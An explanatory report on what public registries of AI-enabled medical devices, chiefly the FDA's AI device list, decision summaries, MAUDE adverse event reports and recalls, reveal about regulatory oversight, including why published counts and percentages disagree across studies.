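# What public registries reveal about AI oversight, and what a frontier AI registry would need to record

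## What public registries record and how researchers study them

A public registry is an organized, lasting set of records about products, companies or events that a regulator or another body keeps open to outsiders. Several registries now cover artificial intelligence, and the most complete ones cover medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell in the United States, publishes a list of AI devices it has authorized since 1995, along with databases of later injuries, malfunctions and recalls. Academic researchers use these records to judge whether AI oversight works, but they can't see the companies' or the regulator's internal files, which limits what they can conclude.

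The FDA has been looking for better evidence of how AI devices perform in the real world, presumably because it finds its existing databases insufficient. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure that performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the devices' performance.

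### What creates a record

Registries differ most in what triggers a new record. An authorization list gains an entry when a regulator allows a product on the market. The FDA's AI list is the main example, and Europe has no dedicated counterpart (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*). MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, gains an entry when somebody reports that a device malfunctioned or may have caused or contributed to a death or injury. Manufacturers must file these reports, and health professionals can choose to (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). The FDA's recall database gains an entry when a company corrects or removes a product that is defective or breaks the rules. Incident trackers, which cover all kinds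 of AI, depend mostly on journalists and volunteers, and gain an entry when a news story or submission reaches the people who run the database.

Because the triggers differ, a missing record means something different in each registry. A device with no adverse event reports may be safe, rarely used, or failing in ways nobody notices. If software misses a tumor and the radiologist misses it too, neither the doctor nor the patient has anything to report at the time. An empty recall history means that the company has no corrective action on record, which could be because the product is sound or because the company is negligent.

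### How a device reaches the market, and the list

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk), and most AI devices fall into Class II (moderate risk). A company with a Class II device usually takes the 510(k) route. It must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and tested performance to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. It does not have to produce independent clinical evidence each time. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that the predicate may itself have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing, so small added risks can accumulate over generations of devices.

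A device of low or moderate risk with no predicate can go through De Novo classification instead. The grant creates a new category with its own product code, and later devices can cite the original device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Of the 1,614 entries on the AI list, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval, according to Alshahrani (2026) in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. A single De Novo grant can be followed by many clearances. In 2018 the FDA granted one for software that alerts stroke teams when a CT scan suggests a blocked large vessel, and by mid-2026 another 85 clearances, from 27 manufacturer groups, had followed under the same product code. Alshahrani does not take the dominance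 of 510(k) as a sign of weak oversight in itself, since it is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of all kinds. But it does mean that the legal test for almost every AI device on the list was a comparison with an older product.

According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the agency identifies authorized devices for its AI list mainly by looking for AI-related terms from its own glossary in each authorization's public summary or the device's classification. The agency warns that the list is "not a comprehensive resource". Manufacturers often write the summaries, so their wording helps determine whether a device is listed. A device whose summary is published late has to wait for a later update. The list also leaves out medical software that Congress excluded from the legal definition of a device, such as programs for hospital administration or general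 wellness and certain tools that support doctors' decisions.

The FDA's method of compiling its list has also changed. When the list stood at 950 devices, the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reported that the agency drew on AI-specific product codes and manufacturers' published material as well as its own summaries. By 2025 the FDA described a search based mainly on terms in the summaries and on classification. An apparent spread of AI into a new medical specialty may therefore partly reflect a change in how the FDA searches. The agency has said that it will explore ways to tag devices built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The copy of the list that Alshahrani took in October 2026 still had only six fields (decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and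 product code), none of which describes the type of AI.

### Why published counts disagree

That copy, dated October 15, 2026, holds the 1,614 entries mentioned above, for decisions between September 1995 and June 29, 2026. Each entry is an authorization, and a device can have several, because an updated version gets its own row when the company files a new submission. Alshahrani grouped the rows by manufacturer and product name and counted 1,195 distinct devices. Aidoc, which sells software that flags urgent findings on scans, had 35 rows for six product names.

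Even studies that count the same thing for the same years rarely match. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 decisions through the end of 2025 in the copy of the FDA's list they downloaded on March 1, 2026. A copy from seven months later has 1,433 for the same period. It has four more decisions for 2025 and one fewer for 2020 through 2022, which suggests that the FDA occasionally removes or re-dates records as well as adding them.

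Most changes to the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices are additions, which come in batches. The FDA once added 171 devices in a single update, and Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reported another 211 in July 2025. MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list, reports that updates sometimes include older devices. As a result, the count for a past year can rise substantially. Lin and colleagues give 108 clearances for 2023, citing the list as it stood in August 2024, while Alshahrani's totals imply 226 for the same year. Late additions are the most likely explanation for most of that gap. A growth curve drawn from the earlier copy would have shown authorizations leveling off in 2023, when they were in fact climbing.

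Other differences come from how researchers count. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) combines FDA data with a radiology catalogue, and its total for early December 2025 is about 70 below Lee and Youn's for the end of that month. Manufacturers are even harder to count. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes an analysis of 1,430 devices from 740 manufacturers, while Lee and Youn report 576 manufacturers for the same number of devices. Alshahrani began with 816 company names and had 559 groups after merging spelling variants and subsidiaries.

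Some differences between counts have no obvious cause. Windecker and colleagues count 903 devices up to August 31, 2024, while Lin and colleagues cite 950 for August 7 of that year. Late additions cannot explain why the later cutoff has the smaller total.

### How a cross-sectional study works

Most research on these registries is cross-sectional, meaning it describes all the records, or a sample of them, as they stand on one date. The work of Lin and colleagues is a good example.

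Lee and Youn studied all 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between September 29, 1995 and July 27, 2023. Because the FDA's list changes so much, a study of it can't be repeated unless it reports its dates. Lee and Youn report the day they downloaded the list and the date of the last decision they included. The two months between those dates gave the FDA some time to post late entries.

The list itself contains little information, but each row has a submission number that also appears in other FDA databases. This number is a linkage key, an identifier that lets a researcher join records from two registries. Lin and colleagues used it to retrieve each device's decision summary, the public document describing the evidence behind an authorization, and then, on November 3, 2024, any adverse event reports and recalls.

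Records are harder to match when they don't share an identifying number. To add European field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a corrective action, Ren and colleagues had to search the regulators' websites of 18 countries by company and device name. They matched 909 notices. Excluding those that concerned only accessories and the like left 686, and removing duplicates left 179, about a fifth of the original matches.

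Researchers then write a codebook, a set of rules for turning prose into data. Three members of Lin's team wrote one covering study design, effectiveness, availability of data, safety and bias, and six people read the summaries and filled it in. Researchers need these rules because the summaries follow no common format. Some describe a validation study in a few sentences and others in several pages, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a passage describes a clinical study or a software test.

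Researchers therefore have more than one person code the same documents and measure how far they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of documents on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

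Suppose two people read 100 summaries and note whether each describes a randomized trial. Both answer no for 90 and yes for 2. They disagree on the other 8, with each person answering yes to four of them. They agree on 92 summaries, but each answered yes only 6 times, and two people who scattered 6 yeses and 94 noes at random would agree on about 89, since 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which is poor. If each person had answered yes 50 times, the same 92 agreements would give a kappa of 0.84. Registry studies often look for rare features, and in those cases raw agreement overstates how reliable the coding is.

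Two members of Ren's team independently sorted the safety notices into standard categories of device problem and reached a kappa of 0.80. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) instead reports raw percent agreement, from 76 to 91 percent depending on the task, so the figures are not directly comparable. Its larger aim was to automate the coding. An earlier team had read 130 summaries by hand in 2021, and by July 2025 the list had 1,247 devices. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract the same kinds of facts and checked a sample against human coders. The model exactly matched the human label for the number of sites in a validation study 82 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to keep a trend line current, but for a rare feature, errors at that rate could outnumber the true cases.

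The last step is to count and compare. Lin and colleagues split their devices at 2021, when the FDA called for more transparency and monitoring, and used chi-squared tests, which check whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. This comparison is fair for the contents of summaries. It is much weaker for adverse events and recalls, because when the team searched, a device from July 2023 had been able to accumulate reports for about fifteen months, compared with 29 years for the oldest device. Ren and colleagues address this with a cohort design, which follows each device from authorization until a recall or the end of the study.

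### What a count leaves out

Comparing counts requires a denominator, a total to divide them by, and time on the market is one example. If one device has ten adverse event reports and is used in 3,000 hospitals, and another has two reports and is used in 20, the second has thirty times as many reports per hospital. The FDA's list shows which devices are authorized for sale but not how much they are used, so researchers divide by the number of authorizations instead. Lin and colleagues note that AI devices have lower rates of adverse events and recalls than earlier studies found for other 510(k) devices. Because these rates are per authorization, they can't show whether the AI devices are safer or doctors simply use them less.

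A second difficulty is that counts based on FDA decision summaries measure only disclosure, meaning what the company and the FDA put on the public record. If a summary mentions no clinical study, a researcher cannot tell from it whether the company ran one, or what evidence the FDA examined and how closely. A company that ran a good trial and reported it in one line will look worse in a study based on these summaries than a company that ran a weak trial and described it at length.

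Windecker and colleagues sorted 903 devices into three groups based on their public documents. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not specify either way for 180. Merging the last two groups would have given a count of 398 devices "without a clinical study", even though the documents for 180 of them do not disclose whether one was done.

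The significance of such gaps is disputed. Lin and colleagues accept that summaries may omit some of what a company submitted, but they expect most of the safety and effectiveness data to be there. However, the FDA warns on its own page that the summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain. On the agency's account, a missing safety assessment is good evidence that the public cannot see one, but rather weak evidence that nobody did one.

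Checking is the hardest of the three to observe. The FDA states that every listed device has passed a focused review of its safety and effectiveness, but outsiders have little evidence with which to test this. Ren and colleagues found an official FDA document explaining the agency's decision for only 46 of 903 devices. Refusals would also be informative, since they would show the FDA rejecting evidence it found inadequate, but the list includes only authorized devices, so readers can't use it to work out how often the FDA has refused one.

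## What the FDA's list of AI devices shows about evidence before authorization

Outsiders can't watch an FDA review, so a device's decision summary is usually the closest they get to the evidence for it. Several research teams have read hundreds of these summaries, and all found that most leave out basic facts about how the company tested its product. Their numbers differ widely on some questions. One team linked 39.4 percent of devices to a peer-reviewed paper, while another linked 0.9 percent. The omissions are also hard to interpret, because a company whose summary mentions no study may have not done one, kept it private or never needed it.

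### What the summaries leave out

Lin and colleagues found that 323 of the 691 summaries they reviewed (46.7 percent) did not report a study design. Of the other 368, only 6 described a randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients receive care that uses the device. Of the 305 summaries that gave the timing of data collection, 252 described purely retrospective studies. In a typical retrospective test, the company runs its software on scans already in a hospital's archive and compares the output with the diagnoses that doctors settled on. This is quick and can measure accuracy well, but it can't show whether doctors act on the software's output or whether patients do better as a result.

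Most summaries also lacked accuracy results. Lin's team found sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the device correctly flags, in 166 summaries (24.0 percent). They found specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears, in 152 (22.0 percent). Where companies gave sample sizes, the median was 300 people and the range was 5 to 374,160.

The figure people quote most readily from this work is that 95.5 percent of devices lacked demographic information, but "demographic" here apparently refers only to race and ethnicity. Only 31 summaries counted as reporting demographics, yet 49 gave separate results by sex, which a company can't do without knowing the sex of its participants. Lin's team also sorted all 31 by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities. Reporting on age and sex was also rare, but not quite as rare.

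Windecker and colleagues, whose cutoff was 13 months later, examined the 505 of their 903 devices that had a reported clinical performance study. The documents gave no study design for 259 of these. Of the other studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomization and 12 were randomized. The documents gave information by sex for 145 of the 505 devices and by age group for 117.

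The two teams read the same kind of document, mostly for the same devices, but they disagree on how much is missing. Lin's team could tell whether a study was retrospective or prospective for 44.1 percent of devices. Windecker's team could tell for only 27 percent, partly because they looked for a design only where they had already identified a clinical performance study. The teams' results for sensitivity are much closer, with a figure reported for 24.0 percent of Lin's devices and 20.3 percent of Windecker's. Registry studies seem to be most dependable when they count something that takes little judgment to recognize, such as whether a summary gives a sensitivity figure.

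For children, the gap starts with the authorizations themselves. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 952 submissions from 1995 to 2024 and found few devices specifically labeled for patients under 18. The first device exclusively for children reached the market in 2020.

### Percentages that need checking

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues state that 46.7 percent of the 691 devices did not report a study design and 95.5 percent did not report demographics. They give the 6 randomized trials as 1.6 percent, but this is a share of the 368 devices that reported a design. As a share of all 691, the figure is 0.9 percent. Windecker's 12 randomized trials can likewise be 1.3, 2.4 or 4.9 percent, depending on the denominator.

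| | Randomized trials | Share of devices with a stated design | Share of devices with a clinical performance study | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 6 | 1.6% (of 368) | not counted | 0.9% (of 691) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 12 | 4.9% (of 246) | 2.4% (of 505) | 1.3% (of 903) |

These percentages are all correct, but they measure different things. The share of all devices shows how often the public record contains a randomized trial. The share of devices with a stated design covers only cases where companies chose to describe their work. It probably overstates how often companies ran randomized trials, because a company that paid for one has good reason to mention it.

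The paper by Lin and colleagues also contains some slips that matter to anyone quoting it. The abstract gives 385 devices without a sample size, while the text gives 368. Both print 53.3 percent, which fits only 368. A more serious slip concerns the routes to market. The paper links the route to "reporting of safety assessments" and gives 486 of 668 devices for 510(k), 9 of 20 for De Novo and 1 of 3 for premarket approval. Those numbers add up to 496, which is the number of devices whose summaries did *not* report a safety assessment. The true reporting rates are therefore 27 percent for 510(k), 55 percent for De Novo and 67 percent for premarket approval. A reader who trusted the printed line would conclude that the least demanding route produces the best safety documentation, when it produces the worst. (Only 23 devices took the other two routes, so those rates are rough.)

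### Whether reporting has improved

Lin's team compared devices from before and after the FDA's 2021 call for transparency. The share with test data available online rose from 1.6 to 28.4 percent, and the share with a bias assessment, meaning results reported separately for groups such as men and women, rose from 2.5 to 19.3 percent. But the share reporting a safety assessment fell from 36.8 to 13.4 percent, and the share with a peer-reviewed paper fell from 43.7 to 31.9 percent.

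The fall in papers is the easiest to explain. Lin's team collected their premarket data between July 2023 and January 2024, when the newest devices had been on the market for only months, and papers take time to appear. This delay doesn't explain the fall in safety assessments, which come from summaries written around the time of authorization. But "safety assessment" was a very broad category. It included accuracy and reproducibility tests for brain-imaging software, and a list of quality assurance steps, such as design reviews, for a liver-imaging product. A change in how companies word their summaries could therefore produce a fall even if their testing stayed the same. The fall could also be real, and the summaries alone aren't enough to tell.

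One of the improvements is doubtful. The paper reports that the number of devices with reported clinical outcomes rose from 5 to 28, for a total of 33. Elsewhere it counts only 5 devices that reported efficiency and 3 that reported patient outcomes. The only other type of clinical outcome in the codebook was cost, which seems unlikely to account for the other 25.

The date dividing the paper's two periods is also unclear. The paper places 437 devices before 2021 and 254 in 2021 or later, but Alshahrani's much later copy of the list has only 346 entries through the end of 2020, and the FDA rarely removes entries. The earlier group therefore probably includes devices cleared during 2021, which would mean the later period begins around 2022. This would not reverse any of the trends, but it makes them harder to tie to the FDA's call for transparency.

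In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), researchers at Harvard Medical School and elsewhere read the summaries of 168 devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. They found that 15.5 percent reported race or ethnicity and 43.5 percent reported sex. Their baseline was a 2024 review of 692 devices authorized through 2023, in which 3.6 percent reported race or ethnicity and less than 1 percent reported socioeconomic information. The 2025 paper's abstract gives 15.5 percent as the share with "demographic data", but that figure covers only race or ethnicity. The share reporting either sex or race was 45.8 percent.

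Reporting on who took part in the tests has therefore improved considerably, from a very low base, but reporting on performance has improved less. Sensitivity appeared in 32.1 percent of the 2024 summaries, compared with 24.0 percent of those that Lin's team read. The 2024 figures may change, because the researchers used the list as it stood in May 2025, and Alshahrani's copy from October 2026 has 235 authorizations for 2024, 67 more than they counted. The additional summaries could report more or less than the rest.

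### How one list produces both 39.4 and 0.9 percent

Lin's team linked 272 of 691 devices (39.4 percent) to peer-reviewed research. Lunde's team found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of the 1,357 devices authorized through December 5, 2025 (0.9 percent). The larger number of devices can't explain the gap, because Lin's 272 alone would be 20 percent of 1,357.

The difference lies in how each team searched. Lin's team searched MEDLINE and Web of Science, two databases of medical and scientific literature, for each device's name, its manufacturer or the institutions involved, with up to three searches per device. They counted papers of any study design that analyzed the device's performance, whether published before or after clearance.

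Lunde's team used software to search the FDA's own pages for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry of clinical studies, and found 34 devices with a registered trial. They then searched PubMed, a free index of medical research, for papers whose records listed those numbers. A paper therefore counted only if the company had registered the study, the FDA summary included the registration number, the software could read the summary, and the paper's PubMed record listed the number. A device with no such paper counted as having no publication. The team also searched PubMed by device name, but only together with outcome terms such as mortality and readmission. They acknowledge that they could not get the full text of every summary and did not systematically look for published validation studies that nobody had registered.

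The scoping review used as a baseline for the 2024 devices found links to peer-reviewed performance studies for fewer than 2 percent of devices, which is close to Lunde's result but far from Lin's.

Lin's figure is the better estimate of how many devices have something published about them. It could be too high, because a paper may describe an earlier version of the product. In addition, about a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are ultrasound machines, scanners and other imaging systems with AI inside, and a paper on a scanner may contain little about its AI. The figure could also be too low, since companies sometimes publish under a different name from the one they submitted, as Lin's team note. Lunde's figure is better read as a measure of traceability, because it shows how rarely a reader can follow linkage keys from an FDA summary to a registered trial and then to its published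 results.

The same caution applies to the finding in Lunde's title that only 3 devices were tested on patient outcomes. That count covers only the 34 devices with traceable trials. The main endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate for what patients care about in 28 of the trials, a process measure such as workflow in 3, and a patient-centered outcome (death, serious illness, ability to function or quality of life) in 3. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's table lists 4 as retrospective. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Radiology had only 3 trials for 1,059 devices, while cardiovascular medicine had 12 for 126.

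Lin's team also found 3 devices with patient outcomes, but the matching number is a coincidence. They counted summaries that reported any patient outcome, and they gave vital signs as an example. Lunde's team excluded physiological measurements unless the study tied them to clinical outcomes, and they classified each trial by its main endpoint. A device could easily meet Lin's definition without meeting Lunde's. Still, the evidence is most consistent on patient outcomes, since both teams found almost none despite using different definitions and sources.

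Of the 34 trials, nine enrolled fewer than 100 people and another 16 enrolled between 100 and 500. Nine trials reported any analysis by subgroup, and only three of those covered race or ethnicity. Nearly all the trials excluded children. Some of the percentages by specialty are based on very few trials. For example, the paper reports that 33 percent of radiology trials excluded pregnant women, which is one trial out of three.

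### Three readings of a blank field

People often treat a gap in the public record as evidence of what a company did. For example, a university news release by Daniels (2024) claimed in its headline that companies had trained nearly half of the authorized AI devices without data from real patients, but the underlying research had counted devices without published clinical validation data. Validation checks a model after it has been trained, so a company can train a model on millions of real scans and publish nothing about how it validated the result. Similarly, AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported that most of the tools in Lunde's study had not been tested on patient outcomes before clearance, but the study had established that the team could trace only 3 such tests.

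*Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, a preprint, argues that researchers often confuse the rigor of a company's validation with how much of it the public can see, and so infer weak testing from what may be weak disclosure. If a summary contains no clinical study, there are three possible explanations, and there is evidence that each is sometimes true.

Companies often do no study, and many say so openly. Windecker's sample contains 218 explicit statements that no study was done. In a smaller field, *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8 percent of devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on their technical or clinical similarity to a predicate. Since so many companies state that they did no study, some of those that don't say whether they did one probably did none either.

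Some summaries omit performance results from studies the company did. Lin and colleagues linked 272 devices to papers analyzing performance, but found sensitivity in only 166 summaries. Even if all 166 of those devices also had a paper, 106 others would have a published performance analysis and no sensitivity figure in the summary. Sensitivity probably makes no sense for some of the 106, such as software that removes noise from images, and some of the papers may have come out after clearance. Still, a reader who relied on the summaries alone would have underestimated how much evidence existed.

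A device's record may list no clinical study because the FDA did not require one. Windecker's team give the example of software that organizes a radiologist's worklist or links scans in a hospital's image archive, which may not need a clinical performance study to show that it is equivalent to its predicate. A company that modifies its own device can also often file a "special" 510(k), a shorter form of the application. Four of the 7 orthopedic devices that went through that process reported no clinical testing, compared with about 20 percent of the 61 that went through a conventional 510(k). For the special 510(k)s, the lack of reported testing may only reflect a small change to an existing product.

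Outsiders have trouble telling these explanations apart because the FDA's requirements vary. According to AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* (SaMD is software as a medical device), William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and a coauthor, Diab, examined how companies validate radiology AI. They found that designs ranged along a "rigor spectrum" from nonclinical tests to prospective studies, and that the choice varied by use. They say it is hard to work out what a company showed the FDA partly because the agency's framework is intentionally flexible.

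### The defense of the FDA, and its limits

A defender of the FDA could point out that the 510(k) route requires only equivalence, which does not call for a new trial, and that reviewers see far more than the public summary. On this view, researchers are judging the FDA by a standard Congress never set, using documents that were never meant to contain all the evidence.

This is a good answer to the charge of negligence, and Lunde's team largely accept it, writing that a lack of published clinical evidence "does not necessarily indicate deficient regulatory oversight". They object mainly to the legal standard. New drugs and the highest-risk devices need evidence from clinical trials before sale, but nearly all AI devices do not. They propose that companies validate on diverse data before clearance, run prospective studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and follow up with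 multi-center outcome trials of at least 2,000.

The case for that proposal is weaker than the case for better disclosure. Lunde's team concede that the company may have replaced the tested version by the time a long trial ends. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they can't show that AI devices have less evidence behind them than other products that take the same route. If the gap is the same for all moderate-risk devices, the argument is about 510(k) in general. The cost of a 2,000-person outcome trial would also be hard to justify for software that sorts a worklist.

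However, showing equivalence is useful only if there was good evidence for the predicate, and that is often unclear. The 2024 devices in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* relied on 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's AI list. Many companies therefore showed that an AI product was equivalent to a product that, as far as the FDA's list shows, had no AI. That may be reasonable where both products do the same job and bench tests show similar results. But when the new device's summary leaves out information about testing, readers can't assume that someone had already tested the AI in the old device.

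FDA reviewers certainly see more than the public does, but that can't reassure anyone about a particular device. The extra material could be an excellent trial or a few pages of software tests, and only someone with access to the applications could tell which.

### What the blanks still establish

In Windecker's sample, 180 devices had no statement on whether a clinical performance study had been done. If all 180 had a study, the total would be 685 devices, and if none did, it would be 505. Assuming the documents are accurate, between 56 and 76 percent of the devices had a clinical performance study at authorization, whatever the reason for the missing statements.

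The blanks also show directly what doctors and hospitals can't learn from the FDA's public record. A hospital choosing between two products that flag strokes on CT scans needs to know how often each one misses a stroke and whether the company tested it on patients like its own. For most devices, the FDA's summary doesn't give sensitivity, let alone results by race. The buyer lacks this information even if the company ran a superb study and the FDA examined it closely. The hospital can ask the company for its data, but then it depends on the seller's account.

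The law evidently allows companies to disclose more than most of them do and still get FDA clearance. About 97 percent of the devices in Lin's sample took the 510(k) route, yet some summaries gave detailed performance results while others described no study design at all. The jump in the share of devices with test data online, from 1.6 to 28.4 percent, also happened within this route.

Researchers could narrow the uncertainty further by checking blanks in device summaries against what the FDA required. When the agency grants a De Novo classification, it sets special controls, which are requirements that later devices in the same category must also meet. If the special controls for a product code call for clinical testing and a later device's summary reports none, then the FDA did require a study, and either the summary is incomplete or the FDA did not enforce the requirement. Alshahrani identified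 22 De Novo product codes that later devices had reused for 181 clearances. Alshahrani did not examine the summaries, but those 181 clearances would be a sensible place to start.

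## What adverse event reports reveal and what they miss

Gaps in the decision summaries would matter less if people reliably discovered failures once a device was in use. In the United States, this depends mostly on MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports. A failure reaches MAUDE only if somebody notices it, connects it to the device and files a report. With an AI error, any of these steps can easily fail.

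### From a hospital to the public record

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) maintains a common set of codes for adverse events, and its February guide to using them includes an AI example. In the example, software scans chest X-rays and moves suspected pneumonia up the radiologists' queue. It fails to flag a 73-year-old patient with COPD, a chronic lung disease, and the delay in treatment puts the patient in intensive care. Investigators find that the training data had too few elderly patients with other illnesses, so the software mistook shadows common in COPD for normal variation. The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

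In the United States, the manufacturer would have to report such a case to the FDA within 30 days of learning about it. The deadline is five working days when the public needs urgent protection from substantial harm, but MedTech Dive notes that MAUDE doesn't show which reports fall under the shorter limit. Importers and certain health facilities must report too, but more than 95 percent of MAUDE reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. So when a hospital complains about a product, the manufacturer usually writes the public account.

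The record lists the device, its manufacturer, and the dates of the event and the report, and classifies the event as a malfunction, injury, death or "other". *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016) explains that the record also has two free-text passages, one describing the incident and one for the manufacturer's comments and follow-up.

Codes turn this account into data that a computer can count. IMDRF has seven groups of codes and expects every report to include at least one code from each group. The table compares IMDRF's codes for the pneumonia case with the codes a company could use if it so far knew only which device was involved.

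| Code group | Only the device is known | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| A: device problem | A26, insufficient information | A090803, false negative result |
| G: component | G07003, insufficient information | G02008, computer software |
| E: patient's condition | E2401, insufficient information | E0733, pneumonia |
| F: effect on the patient | F24, insufficient information | F04, delay to diagnosis, and four others |
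| B: type of investigation | B21, not yet determined | B24, review of event logs, and B15, analysis of information from the user |
| C: findings | C21, results pending | C1010, AI training or validation problem |
| D: conclusion | D16, not yet available | D19, cause traced to AI training or validation |

A report with only the codes in the middle column is complete and correct under the guide. IMDRF's reasoning is sensible, because an explicit "insufficient information" code shows that the answer is not yet known, while an empty field could be an oversight. But the record improves only if the manufacturer later files a follow-up.

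Only the last two codes in the right-hand column mention AI, and the company can't assign them until it has found the cause. Until then, the codes don't distinguish the case from a false negative caused by other software. Even a search for software problems could miss the case. Ren and colleagues sorted MAUDE reports on AI devices by their top-level A code and used A11 as the category for software, including AI, but the false negative in IMDRF's AI example comes under A09.

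A less careful coder might stop one level higher, at "incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result or readings". According to openFDA, the FDA's public data service, that was the most common problem code in reports the agency received between May 13 and September 10, 2026. It was used 161,618 times, compared with 9,388 for "computer software problem".

### Where an AI error drops out

In IMDRF's example, the hospital and the company work out what went wrong, but a real hospital could miss the error at several points. A radiologist still reads the unflagged X-ray when its turn comes. Even if she spots the pneumonia, the chart shows only a delayed diagnosis, so there is little reason for anyone to ask whether the software should have flagged the scan.

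*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a 2024 plan for a systematic review, lists similar reasons for poor reporting of device problems in general: staff don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in a culture where people don't report. Surveys suggest that many events go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled studies of health professionals and found that about 45 percent had come across an adverse event involving a device, while about 17 percent had ever reported one. Results varied enormously between surveys, and the two figures come from different sets of studies, so dividing one by the other only roughly estimates the share of professionals who have reported an event after coming across one. Someone who reported one event out of ten still counts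 among the 17 percent, so the share of events reported could be much lower than these figures suggest.

It is also unclear when a missed diagnosis counts as a device problem. Every diagnostic test misses some cases. If a company truthfully advertises that its software catches 90 percent of pneumonias, buyers should expect it to miss one in ten, and a single missed patient can't show that the software is defective. IMDRF's guide warns against coding a device's normal function as a malfunction, although it does code the missed pneumonia as a false negative. A defect like the one in version 2.3 would show up as an unusual number of misses among certain patients, which one report can't reveal. Lin and colleagues call for agreement on what counts as an AI-related adverse event, and warn that MAUDE may not capture diagnostic errors that arise as a model's performance drifts over time.

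### What the reports on AI devices contain

Lin's team found 489 adverse events for 36 of the 691 devices they studied (5.2 percent): 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and 1 death. According to research that MedTech Dive describes, reports often classify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so this split is uncertain.

The same team found 113 recalls of 40 devices, including 27 recalls of one device. (The paper's discussion section gives 111 recalls of 39 devices, and its table of recalled devices adds up to 112.) Lin's team attributed 85 recalls to software, a category that covers far more than AI errors. The software faults include a system that could not start up promptly and a duplicate entry in a blood glucose log. Other recalls were for a probe handle that could crack and for lubricating grease that caused artifacts on head scans. One recall, for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and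 treatment, was close to the pneumonia example. Most of the others in the table were for ordinary faults in products that happen to contain AI.

Companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with adverse events (38.9 percent), compared with 26 of the 655 without (4.0 percent). This suggests that the two databases partly capture the same problems, but widely used devices may also have more recalls and more reports, and a recall can itself prompt people to report. Lin's team could not link any adverse event to 26 of the 40 recalled devices. In some of those cases, the company may have caught the fault before anyone reported trouble. In others, people may never have filed reports, or the reports may have lacked the submission number used for matching. A clean MAUDE record is therefore weak evidence that a device has no known faults.

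Of the 254 newer devices, 5 (2.0 percent) had reported events, compared with 31 of the 437 older ones (7.1 percent). Products may be getting safer, but the newer devices had also had less time to accumulate reports. If every device had the same small chance each year of a first report, the older devices would need to have been on the market about 3.6 times as long on average to produce this gap. The oldest had been on sale for decades, so time alone could account for much of the difference. Older devices have also had longer to spread to more hospitals.

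*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) analyzed 943 MAUDE reports on AI devices and found that important fields were often empty and that some reports labeled user errors as malfunctions. It counted a field as missing if it was blank or marked "no information", but not if it was marked "not applicable", so more useful information could be missing than it reported. It also notes that a device with more reports isn't necessarily worse. A company that encourages customers to complain and passes on every complaint will have a longer record than one that does neither.

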